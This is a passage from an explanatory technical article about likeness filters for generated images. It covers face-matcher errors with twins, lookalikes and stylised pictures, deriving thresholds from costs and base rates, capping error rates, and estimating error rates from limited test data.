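One pair of twins is weak evidence, but larger tests show the same result. *Revisiting Face Recognition for Monozygotic Twins* (Zang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 test in which NIST set each algorithm's threshold to accept 1 in 10,000 pairs of people who were not twins as the same person. At those thresholds, most of the algorithms accepted one identical twin as the other 98% to 99% of the time, and even the best did so 47.5% of the time.

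Zang and colleagues also collected photographs of 80 pairs of celebrity twins and had 12 matchers sort pairs of pictures into "same person" and "different people". This time they set the thresholds using other twins, which made the task fairer. The matchers were right 73% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On standard test sets, the same matchers average 97% or more. Results also varied widely between pairs of twins. One matcher's accuracy was below 60% for 7 pairs and at least 90% for 17.

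Over half of these twins have a mole, scar or other skin mark that tells them apart, but the matchers made almost no use of it. When Zang and colleagues edited a mark out of photographs of the actress Tamera Mowry, the embedding distances to photographs of her twin sister, Tia, barely changed. The distance between each edited photograph and its original was close to zero. One likely cause is that developers often flip training photographs left to right, which makes the network less likely to use the position of a mark.

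People do use such marks. In an earlier experiment that Zang and colleagues describe, 25 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed one person or twins. They were right 93% of the time on average, and often mentioned moles, scars or freckles. A filter might therefore give almost the same score to two pictures of the senator, one with a politician's famous birthmark and one without, even if the birthmark makes viewers think of that politician.

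Unrelated lookalikes cause the same problem. Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues (2022) found in *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations* that lookalikes get very high similarity scores and significantly raise the false match rate. The researchers then trained a second classifier to separate lookalikes from true matches, using the differences between the two embeddings. At the setting where its two error rates were equal, each was about 2.7%. That would help at a border gate, where a lookalike is an impostor. It's less obviously useful to an operator enforcing a likeness rule, since a generated lookalike may be what the rule prohibits.

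*Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) treated unrelated people as potential lookalikes if their similarity score was above the average for pairs of twins. It also trained a separate network to recognise highly similar faces, whose scores had little correlation with those of ordinary matchers. Two reasonable ways of measuring resemblance can therefore give different results about which faces are most alike, so the choice of matcher partly determines what a likeness filter treats as a likeness.

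### How false matches grow with the list

Lookalikes are rare in any small group of people, but a longer protected list gives each generated face more chances to resemble someone. Let f be the false match rate for one comparison and N the number of comparisons. The chance that a single comparison produces no false match is 1 − f. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of the N produces one is (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

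FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N

When N × f is small, this is close to N × f, so ten times as many people means about ten times as many false matches. The table shows the result for a false match rate of one in a million and the rate needed to keep the FPIR at 0.1%.

| People on the list | FPIR if f is 1 in a million | f needed for an FPIR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 100 million |
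| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1 in a billion |

With a million people on the list, each face gets one false match on average. Some faces get several and 37% get none, which is why the FPIR is 63% and not 100%.

NIST gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against photographs of 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 2,000 per visitor, or about five a day, which casino staff can investigate. At the same rate, a generator that produced 10 million faces a day and checked them against 1,000 people would have about 10,000 false matches a day.

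The chance that an image produces a false match rises with the number of comparisons made. If a crowd scene has 20 faces and each has a 0.1% chance of a false match, the image has a chance of about 2%. Storing several photographs of each protected person also adds comparisons, but these aren't independent, because a face that resembles one photograph of a politician will probably resemble the others.

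Under the formula, a short list may also allow a lower threshold. If the Cognitec software followed it, an FPIR of 32.6% at a threshold of 0.70 would imply a false match rate of about 2.2 in a million. With 1,000 reference images instead of 180,000, the FPIR would then be about 0.2%, the same as the laboratory measured at 0.85 on the full database. An operator protecting 1,000 people could then use 0.70 and find 99.8% of true matches instead of 97.4%. But the laboratory tested only one size of database, so the operator would have to confirm these rates on the shorter list.

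Some search algorithms don't follow the formula, which assumes that the system compares the new face with every stored one and sorts the results. NIST explains that many systems do work this way, but others adjust each score based on the rest of the database, or organise the stored faces so that the software can skip most comparisons. With some of these, the FPIR stays roughly constant as the list grows, but the score for a given pair of faces can then depend on who else is on the list. Adding a hundred actors might change the senator's score against a politician who was already there. NIST advises testing the search itself instead of predicting its errors from one-to-one comparisons.

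The formula also uses a single f for each matcher, but f depends on whose faces are being compared. Matchers confuse two people far more often when they are of the same sex and similar ancestry, so the make-up of the list matters as well as its length.

### Faces that belong to nobody

The testers in the police test knew whom they had photographed, so they could check the result of every search. The senator in the hotel bar may not be a real person. If his face scores 0.4 against a real politician's, no record can show whether the match is true or false.

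In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave four image generators the names of 1,269 public figures, from the very famous to the obscure, and an invented near miss for each, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. They used ArcFace to measure how similar the faces generated from each real name were to the person's Wikipedia photograph. The generators often reproduced the real face for famous names but tended to make up a plausible one for unfamiliar names. Similarity also differed between generators. For the celebrity Casey Wilson, images from two versions of Stable Diffusion XL had average similarities above 0.37, while those from two Flux models stayed below 0.07.

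These similarity scores are continuous, with no natural gap between the scores of reproduced faces and those of invented ones. An invented face might score fairly high against a real politician by chance. Whether that counts as a matcher error or a likeness depends on how close a resemblance the operator's rule prohibits.

An image generator may not give an invented person a consistent face. Zang and colleagues asked the chatbot Grok for pictures of two imaginary twins, Karrie and Karla Bowyer, with varied hairstyles, expressions and ages. The matcher's scores put two pictures of Karrie about as far apart as a picture of Karrie and one of Karla. An operator therefore can't build a test set of same-person pairs by repeatedly asking a generator for the same fictional person.

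Generated faces can also score too high. *MYSTIQUE* (2026), a study of methods for transferring one person's face onto another's performance, measured each result's average similarity to 24 photographs of the target. On two matchers, results from the face-swapping tool InSwapper scored higher than a real photograph of the target. The study attributes this to how the matchers process the images, not to a closer resemblance, and leaves those scores out of its rankings. It also avoids judging its own system mainly by AdaFace, a matcher used in training that system. A filter's operator should take the same precaution, because a generator trained to score well on a particular matcher may do so without producing faces that look much more like the person.

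Copying a photograph's composition can inflate scores too. *Meta-LoRA* (2025) found that some generators tend to repeat the pose or gaze of the reference photograph, and that matchers give those images higher scores as a result. It proposes comparing the generated image with other photographs of the same person. A likeness filter could do this by storing several photographs of each protected person in different poses and averaging the scores.

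### Makeup and anime

Stylised pictures cause the opposite problem, because the matcher's score can be too low even when viewers recognise the person. Dai and colleagues used image generators to add makeup to photographs of 100 people and to turn photographs of 50 others into anime portraits. Because they started from photographs, they knew who each picture showed. They set ArcFace's thresholds on ordinary photographs, at false match rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and used the same thresholds for the altered pictures. They then repeated the test with other generators.

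| Altered pictures | Right person ranked first | True pairs accepted at 1 in 1,000 | True pairs accepted at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makeup | 87.0% | 75.5% | 56.8% |
| Makeup, another generator | 90.7% | 69.7% | 40.9% |
| Anime | 94.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| Anime, three other generators | 78.7% | 64.2% | 52.3% |

ArcFace usually ranked the right person first, so the embeddings still contained a lot of information about identity. But the scores dropped, many of them below a threshold chosen for ordinary photographs. On the second makeup generator, ArcFace ranked the right person first for nine in ten pictures but accepted only four in ten true pairs at the stricter threshold.

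A real filter would probably do worse. A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 gives an FPIR of 9.5% against a list of 1,000 people, which is too high for most uses, and a stricter threshold would miss even more of the altered faces. How much these misses matter depends on the rule. A ban on photorealistic likenesses wouldn't cover most anime portraits, but it would still cover photographs of people in heavy makeup.

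Dai and colleagues added a small correction module to ArcFace that shifts the embeddings of altered faces back towards the embeddings of ordinary photographs. At the stricter threshold, the module raised acceptance from 56.8% to 88.1% for makeup and from 75.5% to 92.5% for anime. The gains were smaller for pictures from generators it had not been trained on, where acceptance reached only 51.5% for makeup and 60.2% for anime. Retraining the whole matcher on the altered makeup pictures lowered acceptance to 47.3%. An operator could also lower the threshold for stylised pictures, but would first have to measure how often pictures of different people match in that style.

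### Scores and human judgement

If the rule is about what viewers recognise, a matcher's score is useful only to the extent that it matches their judgement. Alper and colleagues asked online workers to rate, on a five-point scale, how much generated pictures of 100 celebrities resembled real photographs of them. The correlation between these ratings and ArcFace's similarity scores was 0.56 (1 would be perfect), which means a straight-line relationship explains about 31% of the variation in the ratings. The correlation was much weaker for some racial groups than for others.

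*Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) found much closer agreement for group pictures. In its study, 25 people looked at 22 pairs of generated images, each showing several faces, and chose the image in each pair whose faces were less alike. The average cosine similarity between the faces had a correlation of 0.91 with their choices. But this task was easier because one image in each pair came from a system designed to make faces more varied, so many of the differences were probably obvious. For a likeness filter, the matcher's scores need to match human judgments near the threshold, where differences are small.

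In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) compared six neural networks with human judgements of face similarity. The networks had the same basic design but different training, and 864 people arranged pairs of artificial faces by how different they looked. Some pairs were random, and others were chosen because the networks made conflicting predictions about them. On front-facing computer-modelled faces, no network predicted people's judgements as well as the variation between people allowed, and the gap was wider for the pairs with conflicting predictions. On randomly selected photorealistic faces, the network trained to identify people in real photographs did best. Face recognition is therefore a sensible starting point for judging realistic images, even though it doesn't fully match human perception.

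Part of the gap comes from which features people notice. In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) showed people a face and two edited versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. The proportions of the face and the height of the forehead affected their choices more than the size of the mouth or the colour of the lips. White and Asian participants also weighed some features differently depending on whether the face was from their own group or the other. Huang and colleagues trained a model on these judgements, and it agreed with people 87% of the time. That figure probably overstates how well the model would work in a likeness filter, because they left out comparisons where 30% to 70% of people chose the same version, which are the closest to borderline cases.

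An operator can check its own matcher by sampling generated images from narrow score bands and asking reviewers whether each image is a likeness of the person it matched. If 5% of the answers are "yes" for images scoring around 0.3 and 95% are "yes" for those around 0.4, a threshold between the two would match human judgement fairly well. If the share rises only from 40% to 60% over the same range, reviewers would reverse many of the filter's decisions wherever in that range the operator set the threshold.

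## Deriving a threshold from costs and base rates

An operator can calculate its threshold if it can say how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The calculation uses the probability p that an image is prohibited, the cost F of a false block, and the cost M of a miss. The classifier must be calibrated so that its score can be used as p.

### The cost rule

If the system blocks an image, there is a chance of 1 − p that the image was permitted, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × F. The expected cost of releasing it is p × M. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to

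p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. It drops to 0.2 if a miss is four times as bad as a false block, and rises to 0.8 if the reverse is true. The picture of the senator in the hotel bar scored 0.7, so the system would block it in the first two cases and release it in the third.

Only the ratio of M to F affects the result, so the operator doesn't have to express either in money. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a more general version in which correct decisions can also have costs. F is then the extra cost of blocking a permitted image compared with releasing it, and M is the extra cost of releasing a prohibited image compared with blocking it. Suppose releasing a forged picture would do 10 units of harm, and blocking it would annoy a paying customer at a cost of 1. If the operator counts that annoyance, M is 10 − 1 =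 9. Elkan warns that it is easy to measure different costs from different baselines, and recommends measuring every outcome against the situation before the decision.

Under this rule, a filter can be right to block an image that is probably permitted. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. If a miss is four times as bad as a false block, a filter should block images with a 25% chance of being prohibited, and three in four of those blocks will be mistakes.

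The customary threshold of 0.5 therefore suits a calibrated classifier only if the two errors are equally bad. If one error is worse, an operator could keep 0.5 and retrain the classifier with different weights on the training examples. To get the effect of a 0.2 threshold, the operator would give each permitted example a quarter of its original weight. Elkan recommends leaving the training data unchanged and moving the threshold, because reweighting has little effect on some common learning methods.

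### Correcting scores for the base rate

The formula has no term for the base rate because p already depends on it. If the operator calibrated the classifier on a test set with a different share of prohibited images, it has to correct p first. Elkan proves how to do this, and the result is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

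Suppose half the images in the calibration set were prohibited, but only 5% of images in real traffic are. The base-rate odds are then 1 to 1 in the calibration set and 1 to 19 in traffic, so the odds that the senator image is prohibited must be divided by 19. Its probability of 0.7 is odds of 7 to 3, which become 7 to 57, or a probability of about 0.11. With a threshold of 0.2, the correction changes the decision from block to release.

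The correction assumes that only the proportions have changed. This assumption may fail for an output filter because the system has already refused the most blatant requests, so the prohibited images that remain could be harder to spot than those in the test set.

### The slope of the ROC curve

An operator can also apply the cost rule to the ROC curve, which needs only measured error rates and no calibrated scores. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, give the expected cost per image. With b for the base rate and FPR for the false positive rate, it is

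cost = b × (1 − recall) × M + (1 − b) × FPR × F

Two operating points cost the same if the line between them has a slope of

slope = ((1 − b) / b) × (F / M)

The operator can start at the bottom left of the curve and keep lowering the threshold as long as the next step is steeper than the critical slope. If the base rate is 5% and a miss is twice as bad as a false block, the critical slope is (0.95/0.05) × 1/2 = 9.5. On the 1,000 invented images from earlier, the slope is about 44 from 0.9 to 0.7, 19 from 0.7 to 0.5, and about 8 from 0.5 to 0.3, so the operator should stop at 0.5. The cost rule gives the same result, since F/(F + M) is one third and the rule blocks images scored 0.5 but not those scored 0.3.

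Provost and Fawcett's example has five negatives for every positive. If misses and false positives are equally costly, the critical slope is 5. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false positive, the slope falls to 1/5, and the best point lies on a much flatter part of the curve, where the system blocks more.

The curve can also rule out some options before anyone has agreed on costs. With the invented classifier, a threshold of 0.9 catches 18 prohibited images with 2 false blocks, and 0.7 catches 32 with 8. Suppose a rival classifier catches 22 with 5 false blocks. The rival is never the best choice, even though neither of the first two options beats it on both counts. Moving from the first option to the rival means accepting 3 more false blocks to catch 4 more prohibited images, and accepting another 3 would then catch 10 more. Anyone willing to make the first trade should also make the second.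 Provost and Fawcett call the boundary formed by the remaining options the *ROC convex hull*.

### A million images

The police-database test described earlier provides real error rates. Suppose a generator produces a million images and 1% of them, or 10,000, are prohibited likenesses. In the table, those 10,000 correspond to searches for people who were in the database, and the other 990,000 correspond to searches for people who were not.

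| Threshold | Prohibited images blocked | Misses | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9,190 | 810 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.85 | 9,740 | 260 | 1,980 | 83% |
| 0.80 | 9,900 | 100 | 26,730 | 27% |
| 0.75 | 9,950 | 50 | 129,690 | 7% |
| 0.70 | 9,980 | 20 | 322,740 | 3% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 catches 550 more prohibited images and adds 1,980 false blocks, or about 3.6 for each extra catch. Lowering it again to 0.80 catches only 160 more and adds 24,750 false blocks, or about 155 for each extra catch. An operator should therefore choose 0.90 if it thinks a miss is less than 3.6 times as bad as a false block, 0.85 if it thinks a miss is between 3.6 and 155 times as bad, and a lower threshold only if it thinks a miss is more than 155 times as bad.

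If only 0.1% of the images are prohibited, each step catches a tenth as many prohibited images while the false blocks hardly change:

| Threshold lowered | False blocks per extra catch, 1% prohibited | False blocks per extra catch, 0.1% prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 3.6 | 36 |
| 0.85 to 0.80 | 155 | 1,561 |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | 2,059 | 20,779 |
| 0.75 to 0.70 | 6,435 | 64,935 |

With the same classifier, an operator that considers a miss ten times as bad as a false block should use a threshold of 0.85 at the first base rate and 0.90 at the second. Two operators with similar rules can therefore both be right to use different thresholds if one attracts many more users who want fake pictures of politicians.

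These figures are only illustrative. The error rates come from good photographs of real people, and nobody has shown that a likeness filter on generated images would match them. The small rates are also imprecise because they are rounded. The National Physical Laboratory reports a false positive rate of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85, so the unrounded rate could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%. That range alone means between 2.7 and 4.5 false blocks per extra catch on the first step. The rounding hardly matters, though, because the gap between the first step and the second is so large.

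### Capping one error rate

Many operators would rather promise to block no more than 1% of permitted images than decide how much worse one kind of error is than the other. They can use the *Neyman–Pearson rule* from hypothesis testing, which caps one error rate and minimizes the other within that cap. On the police figures, a 1% cap on false blocks gives a threshold of 0.85. Capping misses at 1% of prohibited images instead gives a threshold of 0.80 and, at a base rate of 1%, nearly 27,000 false blocks per million images.

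Setting a threshold by capping the false positive rate requires neither costs nor a base rate. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) illustrates this with two bell curves of scores, centred on 0 for negatives and 2 for positives. A 5% cap puts the threshold at 1.65, however common positives are. The threshold that minimises total errors is 1 when the two groups are the same size. When positives are twice as common as negatives, it drops to about 0.65, and the false positive rate rises to 25.7%. An operator that has promised users a low false positive rate would want to avoid that increase.

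But a fixed cap can be very wasteful when violations are rare. With the same two curves and a 5% cap, the filter makes nearly 8 false blocks for each prohibited image it catches if 1% of images are prohibited, and about 78 if 0.1% are.

A cap also implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false block. *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning* (Tian and Feng, 2021) connects the two approaches through duality, a mathematical technique that converts a limit on an error rate into a weight on that error. In the police example, the 1% cap leads to a threshold of 0.85. Of the five thresholds, this one results in the least total harm if a miss is between 3.6 and 155 times as bad as a false block at the first base rate, and between 36 and 1,561 times as bad at the second. An operator that keeps the same cap while violations become ten times rarer is acting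 as if each miss had become about ten times worse.

Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, defends the Neyman–Pearson rule for medical screening, where some harms, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to quantify and doctors give one kind of error priority. A filter's operator has a similar reason to use it if they have made a contractual promise about false blocks or don't know the base rate. Otherwise, the cost rule is usually better, because few people think that blocking 1.0% of honest users' images is acceptable but blocking 1.1% is not, whatever the extra blocks would prevent.

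An operator that caps the false positive rate also has to make sure the filter stays within the cap. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 examples each. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the false positive rate in that data to 5%. Only about half of those thresholds had a true false positive rate within the cap. Their alternative method leaves a margin. With 1,000 permitted test images and a 1% cap, the simulated method lets 10 images score above the threshold, while theirs allows only 4 in order to be 95% sure of meeting the cap.

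A margin lowers recall, sometimes by a lot. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied a 1% cap on false positives to classifiers for phishing and spam emails. With a threshold chosen on validation data in the usual way, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails. Choosing the threshold by ranking scores against those of 2,000 emails known to be legitimate reduced false positives to 0.8% and recall from 93.8% to 87.5%. For another model, GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o had given only ten different scores, and the threshold that satisfied the method flagged just 0.1% of legitimate emails, leaving most of the allowance unused. Averaging three runs with some randomness gave finer scores and raised recall to 73.2%, still within the cap.

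### An image that 55% call a likeness

So far, p has been the probability that an image is prohibited, which assumes that every image is either prohibited or permitted. For a borderline case, it may make more sense to let the costs vary with the share s of judges who see a likeness. Releasing the image then costs s × M, and blocking it costs (1 − s) × F, so the filter should block when s exceeds F/(F + M). If s is uncertain, its expected value is enough, because both costs are linear in s.

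A filter trained on majority labels estimates the probability that more than half the judges see a likeness, not the expected share who do. If exactly 55% of judges are known to see the politician in the senator's picture, the expected share is 0.55, but the probability of a majority is 1.

Suppose a false block is twice as bad as a miss, so the threshold is two thirds. Take M as 1 and F as 2. For a picture that 55% of judges call a likeness, the expected cost is 0.45 × 2 = 0.90 for blocking and 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 for releasing, so the filter should release it. A filter that uses the probability of a majority ignores these costs once the judges' split is known. It blocks this picture because that probability is 1, and would do so even if a false block were a hundred times as bad as a miss. If only 45% of judges call a picture a likeness, the probability is 0, so the filter releases it however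 harmful a miss would be.

The expected share, like a soft label, does not distinguish factual doubt from vagueness. Suppose the picture is equally likely to show a politician whom 95% of judges would recognise or a stranger whom 15% would mistake for him. The expected share is again 0.55, but the probability of a majority is now only 0.5. *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (Keefe, 2016) discusses a philosophical version of this idea defended by Nicholas Smith, in which a borderline statement can be partly true and "degree of belief is expected truth-value".

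Treating a question of fact this way can be a mistake. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) notes that if independent judges are more often right than wrong and their errors are random, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of judges grows. If each judge has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 101 judges is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. If the judges are deciding which of two people was in a photograph, a 55% share can therefore be strong evidence. But if they know all the facts and disagree about how close a resemblance must be to count, asking more judges only measures the 55% more precisely.

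Costs may also not be proportional to the share. Proportionality is plausible for the harm to a politician's reputation, since each viewer who recognises him adds to it. But if the main cost is a lawsuit that depends on a jury's verdict, the operator should estimate the chance of losing. And if a picture will reach ten million people, a 10% share means a million people see the politician, so the harm may already be close to its maximum.

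Calibration tests can also mislead an operator that wants the expected share. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) shows that a classifier that perfectly predicts the spread of human judgements looks badly calibrated against majority labels. For example, if 55% of the judgements on each image in a group are "likeness", a perfect classifier scores each image at 0.55. The majority label for every image is "likeness", so the test reports a gap of 45 percentage points. An engineer who corrects that gap turns the score from the expected share back into the probability of a majority.

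The share may be difficult to estimate in any case. The soft labels described earlier are the natural training data, but *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested them on posts that annotators had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither, and found no significant improvement on any group of disputed posts. About 70% of the soft-label model's predictions on those posts still matched the majority label.

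### Probability and severity

M, which measures how bad a miss is relative to a false block, can vary from image to image. A picture of a senator taking a bribe and one of the senator eating ice cream might both score 0.7 for likeness, but the first could do far more damage. If a miss on the bribe picture is five times as bad as a false block, the threshold is about 0.17 and the filter blocks it. If a miss on the ice cream picture is only a quarter as bad as a false block, the threshold is 0.8 and the filter releases it. Elkan makes the same point about card payments, where the cost of approving a fraud depends on the size of the transaction.

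A score that measures only the probability that text is unsafe can't distinguish mild harm from severe harm. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first sentence might be more likely to count as unsafe, while a reader might think the second describes worse harm. The filters described in the guide block content based on probability alone.

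Google Cloud offers a second method that uses severity as well as probability and blocks a response if either score reaches the chosen level. This method is the default for developers who call the service from code, while the settings in Google Cloud's web console use only probability. One sample response has a hate speech probability of 0.11, which Google labels "negligible", and a severity of 0.28, which it labels "low". At the strictest setting, the severity score alone would block it.

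Blocking an image when either score is high is simple but differs from the cost rule, which combines the two scores. Suppose an image has a 90% chance of being prohibited, but a miss would be only a twentieth as bad as a false block. The cost rule puts the threshold at about 0.95 and releases the image, whereas the either-score method would block it because its probability is high. An operator can get most of the cost rule's benefit with a few thresholds, for example a low one for likenesses in sexual or criminal scenes and a high one for likenesses in harmless settings.

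### If nobody can state the costs

Choosing a threshold implies a ratio between M and F, even if nobody knows either value. Some readers may object that any number for this ratio looks invented, because a politician's damaged reputation and a user's lost joke have no common unit. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) answers a similar objection in medicine by pointing out that nobody can use a prediction to make a decision without a threshold. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so implicitly treats a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

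The same calculation works for a filter. If the scores are calibrated, a threshold of t implies that a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false block, so 0.05 implies 19 times and 0.9 implies one ninth. If they aren't, this ratio can be misleading. For instance, the F1 peak near 0.1 in *SEA-SafeguardBench* doesn't show that anyone considered misses nine times worse than false blocks. It is safer to review a sample of images that scored just above the threshold. If one in ten is prohibited, the operator is accepting nine false blocks for each additional prohibited image caught.

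Methods that don't state a cost ratio still imply one. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) selects thresholds for text classifiers in two ways. The first uses the Youden index, maximising the sum of recall and the share of permitted outputs released. This corresponds to a critical slope of 1, which implies that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false block when 1% of outputs are prohibited and 999 times as bad when 0.1% are. The second sets the threshold at the lowest score of any harmful example in the test set, so that the classifier misses none of them. This implies that preventing one of those misses would justify any number of false blocks.

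Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 assumes a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false block, and that ratio changes with the classifier's performance. F1 equals twice the number of prohibited images caught, divided by the number blocked plus the number prohibited. Blocking one more image with probability p of being prohibited adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. For the invented classifier, the best F1 is 0.76, which implies a threshold of 0.38 and a miss about 1.6 times as bad as a false block. For a weaker classifier with a best F1 of 0.4, the implied threshold is 0.2 and the ratio is 4. F1 can't be measuring the harm done by a forged picture, because that harm doesn't depend on how good the filter is.

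*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) reports that the classifier it tested had its best F1 on prompts at a threshold of 0.60, but cautions that a threshold chosen this way may not give the fewest harmful answers at an acceptable rate of refusing harmless requests. The language model behind the filter also refuses some requests, so a prompt that the filter misses doesn't always lead to a harmful answer.

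People can often agree on a threshold without agreeing on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* specifies in advance thresholds from 0.05 to 0.30, which correspond to treating a missed cancer as about 19 to 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. In the police example with 1% of images prohibited, someone who considers a miss 5 times as bad as a false alarm and someone who considers it 100 times as bad should both choose 0.85. But with 0.1% prohibited, the first should choose 0.90 and the second 0.85.

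Vickers and colleagues' measure of *net benefit* shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It divides the number of false blocks by the ratio of M to F and subtracts the result from the number of prohibited images caught. With a ratio of 9 and 1% of images prohibited, the net benefit per million images is 9,190 at a threshold of 0.90, 9,520 at 0.85 and 6,930 at 0.80. Compared with 0.85, a threshold of 0.90 is therefore equivalent to missing 330 more prohibited images, and a threshold of 0.80 is equivalent to missing 2,590 more.

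Stating the cost ratio gives people something specific to challenge, though it doesn't make the ratio right. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the cost rule to the release of whole AI models, using the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay. A critic can say that 100 is too low. A threshold of 0.85 given without its cost ratio is harder to criticise, especially for the politicians and users who are affected by its errors and may never learn what the threshold is.

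For the worst content, some people will refuse to say how many false positives they would accept to avoid one false negative. According to Google's guide, developers can adjust or switch off the filters for harassment and hate speech, but not the protections against content that endangers children. If those protections use a score, they still need a threshold, which Google has chosen for all developers.

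## Estimating error rates from limited test data

The calculations above assume that the measured error rates are accurate. The false positive rate is especially hard to measure because it has to be very low, so a test turns up few errors. If a filter wrongly blocks 1 in 10,000 permitted images, a test on 5,000 permitted images has a 61% chance of showing no false blocks. A filter with a tenth of that error rate would probably also show none, so that result wouldn't distinguish the two filters.

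### What zero errors can prove

Suppose the true error rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials produce no errors is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. An operator can ask how large p could be before a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a classifier makes no errors on n independent test examples, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is approximately 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. Iyer (2015) lists papers on it going back to 1981, including a medical journal article titled "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?"

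In the police test, none of the 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database returned anyone at a threshold of 0.90. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/3,914, or about 0.08%, on the error rate, which is equivalent to about 770 false blocks per million permitted images. The earlier calculation for a million images gave a precision of 100% at that threshold because it assumed no false blocks. At the upper limit, precision would be about 92%. An operator would need 300,000 searches without an error to show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

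When a test does produce errors, *Biometric Testing Best Practices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) recommends at least 30 of them for 90% confidence that the true rate is within 30% of the measured rate. At the same confidence, being within 50% takes 11 errors and being within 10% takes 260. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 30% therefore takes about 30,000 independent trials.

At a threshold of 0.85, the police software's false positive rate of 0.2% corresponds to only six to nine errors. If there were eight, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 0.09% to 0.40%. Assuming no false blocks at 0.90, lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 would then add between 1.6 and 7.3 false blocks for each extra catch, compared with 2.7 to 4.5 when accounting only for rounding. Lowering it further to 0.80 would still add far more false blocks per extra catch.

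### Ten pictures of the same person

Both rules assume independent trials, and Mansfield and Wayman call them over-optimistic for that reason. A tester learns less from ten pictures of each of 100 people than from one picture of each of 1,000 people. The 3,914 searches in the police test used pictures of only 401 people, about ten each. If one picture of a volunteer resembles a stranger in the database, that volunteer's other pictures probably do too.

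At the extreme, if all of a person's pictures gave the same result, the test would amount to 401 trials. The upper limit would then be 3/401, or about 7,500 false blocks per million permitted images. The correct upper limit is probably between 770 and 7,500.

At a threshold of 0.80, the National Physical Laboratory found a false positive rate of 2.7%, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.5%. For 3,914 independent searches, the standard error would be √(0.027 × 0.973 / 3,914), or about 0.26%. Roughly 1,050 independent searches would give a standard error of 0.5%. If the searches are also equivalent to about 1,050 independent ones at a threshold of 0.90, the upper limit on the false positive rate there is about 0.3%, or 2,900 false blocks per million. This is a rough estimate, because errors at a stricter threshold may come from an even smaller group of people.

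The laboratory excluded comparisons between identical twins, as Mansfield and Wayman advise. If it had included them, most of the roughly 20 searches using the twins' pictures would probably have returned the other twin at 0.90, and these two people alone would have raised the false positive rate from zero to about 0.5%.

In *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023) simulated a test with 50 people and five images of each. Comparing all 250 images with one another gives more than 30,000 different-person pairs. Several common methods produced confidence intervals that were too narrow, and could make one of two equally accurate matchers look worse. Methods that redraw samples from the test data have particular trouble when the error rate is near zero. If the test contains no errors, no redrawn sample will contain any either, so the interval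 has no width. Fogliato and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, a standard method for proportions, adjusted for the repeated use of the same people.

An operator testing a likeness filter should spread its sample across many users, prompts and protected people, because a thousand images from one user who keeps asking for silver-haired senators provide little evidence about the filter's error rates on other traffic.

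### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Choosing a threshold creates another problem. If an operator tries many thresholds on the same data and keeps the one with the best results, it will tend to pick one that was lucky on those images. It can avoid this in four steps:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
2. Hold out a *calibration set*, a sample of labelled outputs that nobody used to train the classifier or choose the candidates.
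3. Count each candidate's errors on the calibration set and calculate an upper bound on its true error rate.
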